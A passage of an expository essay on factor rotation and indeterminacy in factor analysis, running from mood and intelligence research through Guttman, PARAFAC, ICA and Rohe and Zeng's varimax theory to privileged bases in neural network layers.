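| Nervous | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Sad | −1 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Sluggish | −0.71 | −0.71 | −1 | 0 |
| Still | 0 | −1 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Calm | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | −1 |

Each pair of axes gives four words a zero loading. The varimax score is 0.25 on both pairs and at every angle in between, so with these eight words the criterion doesn't favor any rotation. If the analyst drops happy, sad, astonished and still, the score becomes 0.5 on Watson and Tellegen's axes and 0 on Russell's. Dropping the other four words reverses the result. So when many studies find the same varimax factors, that is good evidence about which words researchers tend to put in mood questionnaires, and weaker evidence about moods.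 The questionnaire Watson and Tellegen published with Lee Anna Clark in 1988 includes "excited" and "nervous" but neither "happy" nor "sad".

The circle also explains an argument over whether good and bad feelings are opposites. The correlation between two words in the table is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is −1 for happy and sad and 0 for excited and nervous. Researchers can therefore find that good and bad feelings are opposite or unrelated, depending on which words they ask about. Both results hold for any choice of axes, so neither helps to choose the axes.

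Both sides had outside evidence. Watson reported in 1988 that health complaints and stress correlated with negative but not positive affect, while social activity correlated with positive but not negative affect. On the other side, Peter Lang and his colleagues showed people pictures in 1993 and recorded their physical reactions. Frowning increased with how unpleasant a picture was, and sweating with how arousing it was.

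These findings are compatible. Suppose one brain system responds to opportunities and another to threats. Both make the skin sweat, but the threat system causes frowning and the opportunity system suppresses it. Sweating would then track the sum of the two systems' activity, and frowning the difference. Each measure would line up with one of Russell's axes, although the causes would lie on Watson and Tellegen's. Lang himself traced the two dimensions back to an appetitive and a defensive system. Showing that an axis is a cause therefore takes more than finding a bodily measure that follows it.

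Many psychologists also linked positive affect to extraversion and negative affect to neuroticism, which would tie the mood axes to the personality axes. But the link is too loose to determine how the axes should be rotated. A table in the Personality Project's *Three Fundamental Dimensions of Personality* lists positive affect alongside both Eysenck's extraversion and Gray's impulsivity, and negative affect alongside both neuroticism and Gray's anxiety.

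### The general factor of intelligence

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused psychologists of treating general intelligence as a real thing. His main argument was that the general factor depends on the choice of axes. Thurstone had made it disappear by rotating the axes, with no loss of fit, so Gould thought it could not be a discovery about the mind.

John Carroll, who had proposed the first practical rotation criterion in 1953, replied in 1995 that Gould misunderstood what factor analysis is for. By then Carroll had reanalysed more than 460 sets of test scores, rotating to oblique axes and then factoring the correlations among the factors. This produced three levels, with many narrow abilities at the bottom, about eight broad ones above them, and general intelligence at the top. In his view, rotation does not remove the general factor, which reappears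 as the reason the rotated factors correlate.

Rotation cannot remove the positive correlations between tests, and to that extent Carroll was right. In the earlier example of correlated abilities, varimax gave two separate skills and no general factor, but word tests and number tests still correlated at 0.45. Yet Gould's point survives in another form. The higher-level factor adds nothing to the fit, and a general factor will turn up in almost any set of positively correlated tests. Shalizi's *Factor Models in Statistics* derives this from a theorem of linear algebra, and the core of the proof is short. Take the table of correlations with the communalities on its diagonal, and write aᵢⱼ for its entries. The axis that accounts for the most common variance has the weights vᵢ, with squares adding up to 1, that make

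∑ᵢ ∑ⱼ aᵢⱼ vᵢ vⱼ

as large as possible. If some weights were negative, making them positive could not lower the sum, because no aᵢⱼ is negative. So there is always a best axis on which no test has a negative loading. An analyst who knows that all the tests correlate positively learns nothing more from finding such a factor. The open question is why the tests correlate.

A single underlying ability is one possible reason. Godfrey Thomson offered another in 1916, and showed with dice that it could produce Spearman's pattern. Suppose that the mind has a large number N of small independent elements, which he later called bonds, and that test i draws on a random fraction pᵢ of them. A person's score is the sum of the elements that the test uses. If every element has variance one, the score on test i has variance Npᵢ. Two tests share about Npᵢpⱼ elements, so their correlation is

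Npᵢpⱼ / √(Npᵢ × Npⱼ) = √pᵢ × √pⱼ

A single factor with loadings √pᵢ would produce correlations of exactly this form, so all the tetrad differences are zero. Tests that draw on 64% and 36% of the elements correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, like the vocabulary and reading tests in the first example, and no element has to enter every test. In this account, a test's loading on the general factor reflects how many elements the test uses.

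In 2006 Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed that abilities help one another to grow. In their mutualism model, each ability grows until it reaches a ceiling, and the other abilities raise that ceiling. Once growth has stopped,

xᵢ = Kᵢ + ∑ⱼ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ

where xᵢ is a person's level of ability i, Kᵢ is the level it would have reached alone, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help it gets from ability j. The K's may be entirely uncorrelated across people. Take four abilities with equally variable K's and set every M between different abilities to 0.1. Solving the equations gives a correlation of 0.27 between any two abilities, and a one-factor model with loadings of 0.52 fits perfectly. If the M's are unequal, the one-factor model may no longer fit, but as long as the influences are helpful and growth settles down, no correlation is negative and a general factor still appears.

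Spearman's and Thomson's accounts differ by more than a rotation. Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, notes that Thomson's model has a different number of hidden variables from Spearman's. Spearman's general factor could accurately describe the correlations and still correspond to no single cause.

### Factor scores remain uncertain after the axes are fixed

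The factor model also leaves people's factor scores indeterminate, a problem often confused with rotation. Rotation is a problem only with two or more factors, but the scores are indeterminate even with a single factor whose loadings are known exactly.

Johnson's example has four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The best estimate of a person's factor score from the four tests is the weighted sum

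f̂ = 0.58 x₁ + 0.24 x₂ + 0.17 x₃ + 0.12 x₄

It has a variance of 0.74, while the model requires the factor to have a variance of 1. The difference has to come from something that the tests do not measure, so every factor that fits the model has the form

f = f̂ + u

where u has a variance of 0.26 and is uncorrelated with all four tests. Apart from that, u can be anything. The remainders of the tests adjust to whichever u one chooses, so the tests' scores, the loadings and all the correlations in the model stay the same.

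Write ρ² for the variance of f̂, which is also the squared correlation between f̂ and the factor. If f̂ + u fits the model, so does f̂ − u. Their correlation is

E[(f̂ + u)(f̂ − u)] = E[f̂²] − E[u²] = ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

This is the lowest correlation two solutions can have, and it occurs when their u's are exact opposites. Louis Guttman published this result in 1955. In Johnson's example, the lowest correlation is 0.48, so one valid set of scores may predict only 23% of the variance of another. If ρ² = 0.5, two sets of scores can both fit the model perfectly and be uncorrelated, and below that they can be negatively correlated.

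Johnson suggests that this is common in intelligence research, because many correlations there lie between 0.3 and 0.6, and a ρ in that range would allow two solutions to correlate as low as −0.82 to −0.28. But ρ is the correlation of the factor with the best combination of all the tests, which is usually much higher than the correlation between two tests. In his own example, the tests correlate at 0.20 to 0.48, and ρ is 0.86.

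The choice of u also affects the shape of the factor's distribution. If u is symmetrical, the ability may be spread evenly about its average, while a skewed u may produce a small group of exceptionally able people with no matching group at the other end. Johnson shows that both versions reproduce the same test scores, so a researcher cannot determine from the scores which is true.

Rotation replaces the factors with mixtures of them and changes the loadings. Guttman's alternative sets of factor scores all have the same loadings, but nobody can compute one set from another. Two analysts could therefore agree on every loading and still mean different variables by "verbal ability".

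### Replies to Guttman

Most psychologists ignored the problem. The mathematician Edwin Wilson had pointed it out in the 1920s, in response to Spearman's work, and Johnson quotes a 1978 history in which James Steiger and Peter Schönemann call the neglect the most striking fact about the subject. Statistical programs obscure the problem by printing f̂, or something close to it, as each person's factor score. But f̂ cannot be the factor, because the model in this example requires five uncorrelated variables, the factor and four remainders, and weighted sums of four tests can produce only four uncorrelated variables.

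David Bartholomew replied in 1981 that the critics had mistaken a random quantity for an unknown constant. Once the test scores are known, a person's factor score has a probability distribution, centred on f̂ and with a variance of 0.26 in the example. In his view, there is nothing more to say about the score once that spread is reported. If the factor is Gaussian, the 95% range is f̂ ± 1.0 standard deviations, or 15 points either way on an IQ scale. Johnson objects that nobody knows the distribution of u and suggests using Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and widens the range to ± 2.3 standard deviations, or 34 IQ points.

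Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, also finds Bartholomew's reply insufficient. Reporting the spread is useful, but the most plausible scores still vary less than the factor in the model, and many other ways of scoring people remain plausible. Peeters instead returns to adding more tests, a solution that the mathematician Piaggio found for one factor in the 1930s. The figures below are for a single factor with a loading of 0.5 on every test.

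| Number of tests | ρ² | Lowest correlation between two valid sets of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Peeters proves that the indeterminacy also vanishes for several factors as the number of variables grows to infinity. The proof assumes that the number of factors stays finite and that each factor influences a fixed share of the variables. Those influences may be weak but must not shrink towards zero, and the variables need not be Gaussian. Peeters concludes that the factor model may be a poor choice for ordinary questionnaires and a good one for data with hundreds or thousands of variables. A layer of a neural network can have that many units, so this indeterminacy should be a bigger problem for psychologists than for people who study large networks, provided that many units reflect each factor.

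But Peeters assumes that some rule has already fixed the rotation. With 400 tests and two factors, an analyst can locate each person almost exactly in the factor space and still have no reason to prefer one pair of axes over another.

### Causes, summaries and hypotheses

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what a factor is. The encyclopedia article *Factor Analysis* defends the realist view that common factors can be causes, because a common factor, unlike a principal component, is not a weighted sum of the tests and can exist apart from them. Johnson's argument shows that this same property makes a factor's scores uncertain, because a factor that analysts could compute from the tests would be only a summary of them.

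Johnson connects the realist view to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that correlated events should have some shared causal structure behind them. The principle is plausible, but it doesn't favour a single general ability over other explanations. Thomson's model also has a shared causal structure, since its tests correlate because they share elements, and so does the mutualism model, where abilities correlate because they act on one another.

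Other people treat factors as summaries. On this view reification is not a danger, every rotation is acceptable, and an analyst may choose the axes that are easiest to describe. Gould called factor analysis a "brutally empirical technique", which suggests that it only summarizes. Johnson thinks the opposite, because someone who cared only about predicting the tests would use f̂ and stop there. Factor analysis adds u, which makes the predictions worse, to get a variable that could explain why the tests correlate. The philosopher John Norton has argued that when theories differ only in parts that no observation can check, those parts are probably fictions. Johnson replies that one cannot delete u, because without it the model's claims about the tests contradict one another.

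Peeters argues from what he calls a "pragmatist-realist" position that if the factor model describes how the data arise and recovers the factors successfully, this success justifies believing in them, whether or not anyone can name them. This is a reasonable argument for believing in the factor space, but not in a particular set of axes, since every rotation recovers the space equally well.

A third attitude is to treat a factor as a hypothesis. Johnson sees factor analysis as an inference to the best explanation, which has to be followed up with other evidence. Adding more tests can provide that evidence, but it can also change which ability the factor represents. Suppose four tests of imagining objects from different angles share a factor, and a researcher adds a test of finding one's way around a town from a description. The new factor may represent the same ability, measured better, or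 a broader ability for spatial reasoning. Johnson suspects there may sometimes be no fact that decides which.

Showing that factors predict something is not enough to support a particular rotation either. In his 2013 book *Factor Analysis*, Suitbert Ertel rejects simple structure, arguing that behaviour has many causes, and rotates so that each test loads on several factors at once. He compares the resulting intelligence factors with school performance and other tests. All the factors together predict equally well on any axes, so this comparison can support his axes only if an outcome depends on one of his factors and not on the others.

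An experiment that changes one factor without changing the others is stronger evidence, especially if several unrelated methods give the same result, as drugs and lesions did in Gray's work. For general intelligence, the corresponding experiment is to train one ability and measure the others. If a single general ability lies behind all the tests, practice at arithmetic should improve arithmetic and little else, unless it changes the general ability itself. If Thomson was right, practice should also improve scores on tests that share the trained elements. If abilities help one another to grow, the gain should spread to other abilities over time.

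The results so far are mixed. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and his colleagues reported on 785 people aged 14 to 25 whom they had tested more than once. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in abstract reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary, as mutualism predicts. But the researchers did not train anyone, so something else could have driven both gains. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed studies that trained people's working memory, and found improvement on tasks like the trained ones but no convincing gain in reasoning. That is evidence against strong mutual help over the weeks such training lasts, though it doesn't rule out help that builds up over a childhood.

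## 1944–2023: conditions under which the data fix the axes

Drugs, lesions and training studies provide evidence from outside the table of scores. Statisticians have asked what an analyst would have to assume for the scores alone to determine the axes. Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956 that, in the worst case, every rotation fits equally well however large the sample.

The indeterminacy result holds when the loadings may take any values, the data come from one population under one set of conditions, and the factors are Gaussian. An analyst can sometimes give up one of these premises. Each method below replaces one with a more specific assumption.

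### Enough zeros in the loadings

Thurstone believed that enough zeros would make the axes unique, but he could not prove it. In 1947 he called his five conditions "probably" sufficient and said the question still needed investigation. The Norwegian statistician Olav Reiersøl answered it in 1950, assuming that the data had already determined the communalities.

Reiersøl's conditions are easiest to picture with two factors. Tests with a zero loading on arithmetical ability lie on one line through the origin, the verbal axis, and tests with a zero loading on verbal ability lie on another. He requires at least two tests on each of these lines, and no other line through the origin with two or more tests. An analyst can then find the true axes by looking for lines through the origin that contain more than one test. With m factors, the lines become subspaces of m − 1 dimensions. Each must contain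 at least m tests that together span it, and there must be exactly m such subspaces.

The earlier battery of four vocabulary, three addition and five story-problem tests fails the condition because each kind of test forms its own crowded line. If the five story-problem tests all used words and numbers in different proportions, only two crowded lines would remain and the axes would be unique. Using the condition therefore means assuming that abilities are absent from many tests and that the mixed tests do not line up with one another. An analyst with real data can't check this exactly, because sampling error scatters the tests around each line.

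### Zeros chosen in advance

In exploratory factor analysis, the analyst rotates the factors until zeros appear among the loadings. In 1969, the Swedish statistician Karl Jöreskog published a general method for confirmatory factor analysis, in which the investigator instead states beforehand which loadings are zero. A program then finds the remaining loadings, factor correlations and unique variances that best fit the data with those zeros fixed, and a statistical test measures how badly this solution fits.

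Suppose a theory of three verbal and three arithmetical tests says that each test loads only on its own factor and that the two factors may correlate. The data consist of 21 numbers (six variances and 15 covariances), and the theory has 13 free numbers (six loadings, six unique variances and one factor correlation), so it places eight testable constraints on the data. A two-factor model without the zero loadings has 17 free numbers, after allowing for rotation, and so places four. The six zeros therefore add only four testable constraints, because rotating oblique axes can always produce two of the zeros, one per factor, whatever the data. If the theory is correct and the sample is large, Jöreskog's test statistic averages about 8 and exceeds 15.5 about one time in twenty.

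Data can contradict a theory of this kind. Suppose the investigator adds a set of story problems and assigns it to arithmetical ability alone, when its true loadings are 0.6 on verbal ability and 0.3 on arithmetical ability. Vocabulary and addition do not correlate, so the model must set the correlation between the factors to zero. It then predicts no correlation between vocabulary and the story problems, but the true correlation is the product of their verbal loadings, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

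However, two theories with zeros in different places can both fit the data. In the battery of twelve tests, one investigator might say that vocabulary tests have no arithmetical loading and addition tests no verbal loading. Another might propose a verbal ability and a story-problem ability, with vocabulary tests loading only on the former and story problems only on the latter. Both models reproduce the correlations exactly, but the second makes seven testable claims and the first five. Someone who preferred the theory with more testable claims would therefore choose the second, even if the first described the causes.

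Exact zeros are also a strict requirement. Robert McCrae and his colleagues reported in 1996 that a standard questionnaire for the Big Five personality traits failed confirmatory tests, although its factors reappeared reliably across samples when the researchers rotated them towards a target. They attributed the failure to the method. Small loadings on a second factor are common in questionnaires, and a large enough sample will reveal all of them. Many analysts respond by freeing the zeros that fit worst, which makes the analysis exploratory again.

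### Factors that change strength

Cattell proposed a different kind of evidence in 1944, under the name "parallel proportional profiles". He reasoned that if a factor is a real influence, a change of circumstances that strengthens or weakens it should change all its loadings in the same proportion. A mixture of two influences won't behave like this if the two change in different proportions.

Suppose that children take the four tests before and after a reading course. The course brings weaker readers closer to the others, which halves the differences in verbal ability but leaves the differences in arithmetical ability unchanged. The table uses the original units because rescaling each test to variance one on each occasion would hide the change.

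| Test | Verbal, before | Verbal, after | Arithmetical, before | Arithmetical, after | First turned factor, before | First turned factor, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Reading | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Addition | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Number series | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

On the true axes, all the loadings in a column are multiplied by the same number, 0.5 for verbal ability and 1 for arithmetical ability. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the word tests' loadings halve and the number tests' loadings don't change, so no single multiplier fits either column.

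The factors' correlations lead to the same conclusion. After the course, verbal ability has a variance of 0.25 and arithmetical ability a variance of 1. If the analyst turns the axes by an angle φ, the covariance of the turned factors is

(1 − 0.25) sin φ cos φ = 0.375 sin 2φ

Before the course, the covariance between the turned factors was zero at every angle φ. Afterwards it is zero only when φ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which just swaps the factors or reverses their signs. At 45 degrees the turned factors now correlate at 0.6. An analyst who requires uncorrelated factors on both occasions can therefore accept only the true axes. If the course had halved the differences between people in both abilities, the covariance would still be zero at every angle, and the second occasion would not help identify the axes.

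Richard Harshman, working among phoneticians at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the idea into a method called PARAFAC, for "parallel factors", in 1970. J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang published the same model independently that year. PARAFAC analyses a block of data, such as people by tests by occasions. The score of person i on test j on occasion t is

xᵢⱼₜ = ∑ₖ fᵢₖ λⱼₖ dₜₖ + remainder

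where dₜₖ is the strength of factor k on occasion t. This version does not need uncorrelated factors. Take the first occasion as the standard, and let D be the diagonal matrix of the factors' strengths on the second. Replacing the factors with mixtures of them, given by an invertible matrix B, turns D into B⁻¹DB. The model requires this to be diagonal as well. If the entries of D all differ, it is diagonal only when B reorders or rescales the factors, which is harmless. Joseph Kruskal gave a more general condition in 1977, under which there can even be more factors than tests.

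The method assumes that each factor's scores rise or fall by the same multiplier for everybody from one occasion to the next. Schoolchildren taking a course break this assumption because they don't all improve by the same proportion. Chemists can often rely on it when they shine light on a mixture of fluorescent substances, because doubling the concentration of one substance in a weak solution doubles its glow at every wavelength. In 1977, Harshman, Peter Ladefoged and Louis Goldstein applied the method to the tongue shapes of five speakers saying ten English vowels, with speakers in place of occasions. They found one factor that raises the front of the tongue and one that raises the back.

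The method finds the axes along which the conditions act. If a noisy classroom doubled the differences in children's overall performance without changing their leaning towards words or numbers, the turned axes would be the ones with proportional columns. An analyst with data from both the reading course and the noisy classroom would find that no pair of axes fits every occasion. That would be a useful warning, but it would not settle which pair should be called abilities.

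### Scores that are not Gaussian

The remaining premise of Anderson and Rubin's result is that the factors are Gaussian. In 1860, while working on the speeds of gas molecules, James Clerk Maxwell showed that independent variables must be Gaussian if their joint density is the same in every direction. Suppose x and y are independent, so that their joint density is a product p(x)q(y), and suppose this density depends only on x² + y². Then ln p(x) + ln q(y) is a function of x² + y² alone. The only smooth functions that split up this way are linear in x² and y², so x and y are Gaussian with the same variance. Independent factors with any other distribution produce a cloud of points that is not round, and its shape contains information about the axes.

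For example, suppose two independent factors are each 0 for 90% of people, and 3.16 or −3.16 with equal probability for the rest. Most people sit at the origin and nearly all the others lie on one of the two axes, so the data form a cross. A person at (3.16, 0) has scores of (2.24, −2.24) on axes rotated by 45 degrees. The rotated factors are uncorrelated, because the product of the two scores is as often positive as negative. But they are not independent, because when one is far from zero, the other nearly always is too. The average product of their squares is 4.5, whereas it would be 1 for independent factors with variance one.

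Showing that the true axes are the only ones with independent factors takes more than Maxwell's theorem. It follows from a theorem that Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich proved separately in the 1950s. If two weighted sums that both contain the same independent variables are independent of each other, those variables must be Gaussian. In 1994 Pierre Comon used this to set out independent component analysis (ICA) for data without measurement noise. ICA first removes all correlations from the data, which leaves only a rotation to find. It then picks the rotation that makes the components as independent as possible, usually by looking for the least Gaussian ones, since sums of independent variables tend towards a Gaussian distribution. In the standard example, ICA separates the voices of two people recorded by two microphones in a room. The result is unique up to order, sign and scale if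 the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian.

### Why varimax can recover the factors

Varimax also uses fourth powers, but users of factor analysis had treated it as a device for making tables readable. Rohe and Zeng (2023), in *Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference*, argued that it is an estimator, a method that finds the true axes when certain conditions hold. They state four conditions:

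1. The people (or documents, or whatever the rows represent) are independent draws from one population.
2. Each person's scores on the different factors are independent of one another.
3. Every factor has variance one.
4. Every factor is leptokurtic.

The last condition concerns kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable rescaled to mean zero and variance one. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian and 10 for the factors in the example above.

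The core of the proof fits in a few lines if all the factors have the same kurtosis, κ. Apply varimax to the columns of factor scores instead of the loadings. The variances are the same on all axes, so the criterion reduces to the sum of the average fourth powers. Let aᵢⱼ be the weight of true factor j in rotated factor i. For m factors, the sum is

3m + (κ − 3) ∑ᵢ ∑ⱼ aᵢⱼ⁴

The squared weights in each row add up to 1, so their fourth powers add up to at most 1, and to exactly 1 only if one weight is 1 or −1 and the others are 0. When κ is above 3, the varimax score is therefore highest at the true factors, up to order and sign. In the example, the score is 20 on the true axes and 13 at 45 degrees. With Gaussian factors, κ − 3 is zero and the score is 6 at every angle.

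In practice, analysts must estimate the rotated copy of the true scores. Rohe and Zeng do this by principal components, and they prove in their main theorem that the rotated components approach the true scores for every row as the numbers of rows and columns grow together. The theorem allows tables made up mostly of zeros, but the average number of nonzero entries per row must eventually outgrow roughly the eleventh power of the logarithm of the number of rows. Because the theorem concerns tables that grow without limit, it offers little assurance for a table of twenty thousand rows with about twenty nonzero entries in each.

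They also connect the condition on kurtosis with Thurstone's zeros. A variable is leptokurtic, meaning its kurtosis is above 3, if it has a finite fourth moment and is exactly zero with probability above 5/6, but not always. For a variable that is 0 with probability q and 1 otherwise, the kurtosis is 1/(q(1 − q)) − 3. This is 1 when half the values are zero, passes 3 when about 79% are, and reaches 8.1 at 90%. The 5/6 threshold is therefore somewhat stricter than necessary for such variables, but it is sufficient whatever the nonzero values are.

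Thurstone plotted pairs of factors and looked for "radial streaks", dense lines of points running out from the origin. He reported that he never interpreted an analysis without inspecting these diagrams. Rohe and Zeng see this as a check for a non-Gaussian distribution. A round cloud would have been a sign that the axes were arbitrary, and Thurstone said that such a figure "leaves one unconvinced".

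### News articles and journals

In their 2020 preprint of the same title, Rohe and Zeng tried the method on 300,000 *New York Times* articles. Their table has a row for each article and a column for each of 102,660 words, with a 1 wherever the article contains the word. Some words and articles have thousands of times more entries than others, so they first scaled down the busiest rows and columns. They computed 50 principal components and discarded twelve that a few unusual articles dominated. Among the remaining 38, the variance dropped noticeably after the eighth, and they rotated the first eight with varimax.

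Plots of one principal component against another showed streaks running at odd angles. After the rotation, the streaks lay along the axes, which means that most articles had sizeable scores on only a few factors. This is good evidence that the scores are not Gaussian and that the axes are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that the factors are independent, because dependent factors can also produce streaks. The plots also make the streaks more prominent, because each shows a sample of 5,000 articles that favored those with large scores.

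The 2023 article replaces this example with citations among 22,688 academic journals. Rohe and Zeng computed the factors from the citations alone, then checked them against the words that were common in the titles of the journals with high scores on each factor. With ten factors, these words indicated recognizable fields such as medicine, psychology, geology and dentistry. This agreement supports the axes as well as the factor space, because a factor that mixed dentistry and geology would have been harder to recognize.

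The number of factors changed the result, however. With ten, the *Annals of Probability* belonged mainly to a mathematics factor, while three leading statistics journals were divided between a computing factor and an economics factor. With fifty, all four journals shared a factor for probability and statistics. With a hundred, that factor split in two. Rohe and Zeng think no single number is correct and that the choice depends on the analyst's purpose. That is sensible for sorting journals by subject, but it is hard to reconcile with a theorem about recovering the true factors, which assumes a fixed number of them. In a separate analysis of 144,136 abstracts that mention factor analysis, Rohe and Zeng judged 11 of 50 factors to be artefacts or anomalies.

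### The published discussion

The Royal Statistical Society printed the article with comments from other statisticians, several of whom examined what happens when the conditions hold only weakly or not at all. Kaizheng Wang gave the simplest counterexample in the discussion, in which one factor is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the other is Gaussian. The first factor has a kurtosis of 1. The sum of fourth powers is 4 on the true axes and 5 on axes turned by 45 degrees, so varimax picks the wrong axes, and more data make this error more certain.

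Peter Bickel and his colleagues drew attention to FastICA, an algorithm that maximizes the sum of the squared excess kurtoses (kurtosis minus 3, the Gaussian value). In Wang's example, this sum is (1 − 3)² + 0 = 4 on the true axes and 0.5 on the rotated ones, so FastICA finds the true axes. Varimax assumes that the data differ from a Gaussian in a particular way, with many small values and a few large ones.

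Marianna Pensky simulated two leptokurtic factors (heavier-tailed than a Gaussian) with no exact zeros. The table gives the typical error in the estimated scores when the data contain no noise. The true scores have a standard deviation of 1.

| Kurtosis | 100 rows, 200 columns | 500 rows, 1,000 columns |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 3.5 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 3.25 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

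With a kurtosis of 9, the error shrank quickly as the table grew. With a kurtosis of 3.25, five times as many rows and columns hardly helped, and the error for the columns' scores rose from 0.32 to 0.42. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to the easiest case gave errors of 0.36 and 0.17. Pensky concluded that low kurtosis can be as much of a problem as noise.

Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, proved that with a fixed kurtosis above 3, varimax needs a sample of the order of m² to recover m factors, ignoring a logarithmic term. The squares of a typical person's m scores add up to about m, so an axis drawn straight through that person gives a score of about √m, whose fourth power is m². Up to about m/2 axes can each pass close to a different person, which adds something like m³ to the sample's total of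 fourth powers. The true axes gain only in proportion to the sample size times m, so in a sample smaller than about m², varimax selects axes that fit a few individuals. This is the capitalizing on chance that Armstrong and Soelberg exposed, and Han and Zhang's result gives a formula for the sample size that prevents it. For a thousand factors, that is about a million rows, multiplied by a constant they do not calculate.

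Yinqiu He and two colleagues pointed out that most test items have right or wrong answers, so the chance of a correct answer follows an S-shaped curve instead of rising in proportion to ability. In their simulations with 500 people and 500 items, varimax still turned the axes roughly the right way, but the individual scores were often far off.

### Sparse loadings and sparse scores

In this literature, "sparse" can describe either loadings or factor scores. A loading is zero if a test doesn't draw on an ability, and a factor score is zero if a person lacks the ability or a document lacks the topic. Reiersøl, Jöreskog and Thurstone made claims about loadings. Rohe and Zeng's conditions concern scores, although they treat rows and columns alike and apply the same conditions to the columns when they also want to recover the column axes. Peter Hoff noted in the discussion of their paper that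 factor analysts have mainly wanted the loadings, while users of ICA have mainly wanted the scores.

Zeros in the loadings can fix the axes even if the scores are Gaussian, because those zeros affect the correlations between tests. When every factor enters every test, zeros in the scores can still fix the axes, but the analyst needs more than the correlations to find them.

The loadings and the scores can also fix different axes. Suppose the earlier example has three word tests and three number tests, each of which loads only on its own ability. Nine in ten people have average general ability, and the rest are much better or worse at everything. Independently, nine in ten have no leaning, and the rest lean strongly towards words or numbers. The loadings have simple structure on the verbal and arithmetical axes, so Reiersøl's conditions hold there. The scores are sparse and independent on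 the axes for general ability and leaning, so Rohe and Zeng's conditions hold there. Varimax recovers the first pair of axes from the loadings and the second from the scores, both without error. Rohe and Zeng's model allows both pairs. It writes the expected table as ZBYᵀ, where Z holds the rows' scores, Y holds the columns' scores, and B is a matrix between them, in this case a 45-degree rotation. The first pair describes what the tests measure and the second describes how people differ, and the mathematics gives no reason to call only one pair the abilities.

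Conditions on the scores are hard to believe for real mental abilities. Most news articles plausibly have nothing to do with baseball, but it is hard to accept that five people in six have exactly no verbal ability, or exactly the average amount. Abilities probably result from many small influences, which tend to produce something close to a bell curve, and Pensky's simulations suggest that a slight departure from that curve would do little to fix the axes. Independence is also doubtful, since even the Thurstones ended up with correlated primary abilities.

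Rohe and Zeng answer that independence is sufficient for their theorem but not necessary, and that the method handles correlated factors well in practice. Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, so the analysis replaces correlated factors with the nearest uncorrelated ones. The resulting error may be small. If two similar factors correlate at 0.3 and varimax treats them alike, each recovered factor correlates with the true one at 0.99. This falls to 0.95 when the factors correlate at 0.6, and to 0.87 when they correlate at 0.85, as the two skills that quartimin found in the earlier example did. But the recovered factors are always uncorrelated with each other, so a reader of the rotated scores would miss the overlap that Spearman and Thurstone argued about. Rohe and Zeng suggest that the matrix B may preserve some of this information. They also quote Kaiser, who reported in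 1970 that, across 40 or 50 studies, factors from nearly the same procedure correlated at 0.99 on average with those from a more refined version. That figure measures agreement between two versions of one method, and nobody knew the true factors in those studies.

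## 2013–2026: rotating the representations of neural networks

The previous section's conditions all concern a table of scores. A researcher studying a neural network has both the table of activations and the network that produced it, and the network's arithmetic may treat some axes differently from others. Whether it does depends mainly on the operations applied between one set of weights and the next.

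### When the next weights can undo a rotation

Take a network that only multiplies. A matrix W₁ turns the input x into hidden activations, and a matrix W₂ turns those into the output. For any rotation Q of the hidden layer,

W₂W₁x = (W₂Qᵀ)(QW₁x)

because QᵀQ = I. Every hidden unit now responds differently, but the new second matrix, W₂Qᵀ, cancels the rotation, and the network gives the same output for every input. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, use this case to argue that a single unit of such a network could represent anything. It is the identity Λf = (ΛQ)(Qᵀf) from factor analysis, with the next weights in place of the loadings.

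Most networks also apply a nonlinear function to each unit before the next multiplication. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Suppose two inputs give a pair of hidden units the values (1, −1) and (2, −2). ReLU turns these into (1, 0) and (2, 0), which are still different. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees before the ReLU, the values become (0, −1.41) and (0, −2.83). ReLU then turns both into (0, 0), and no later weights can recover the difference.

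In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes of axes the next layer's weights can undo for each kind of nonlinear function. With ReLU, the change may only reorder the units and multiply them by positive numbers. With the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, it may only reorder them. For ReLU, suppose a new unit mixes two old ones as ax + by. Its output after ReLU has a crease along the slanted line ax + by = 0, but the outputs of the two old units have creases only along the axes, so no weighted sum of them can match it. A layer of 256 units therefore has 32,640 free angles if nothing nonlinear follows it, and none if a ReLU does.

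*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains the usual term for this, "privileged basis". A layer has a privileged basis if something in the architecture makes meaningful directions more likely to line up with the units. Even then they often don't, so a privileged basis makes it reasonable to look at single units but doesn't guarantee that they mean anything.

Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in many language programs, are the standard example of a layer without a privileged basis. The popular skip-gram method trains a vector u for each word and a vector v for each context, and its training objective depends only on the scalar products u·v. For any rotation Q, (Qu)·(Qv) = u·v, so rotating all the vectors together leaves the objective unchanged, just as rotation leaves the likelihood unchanged in a Gaussian factor model.

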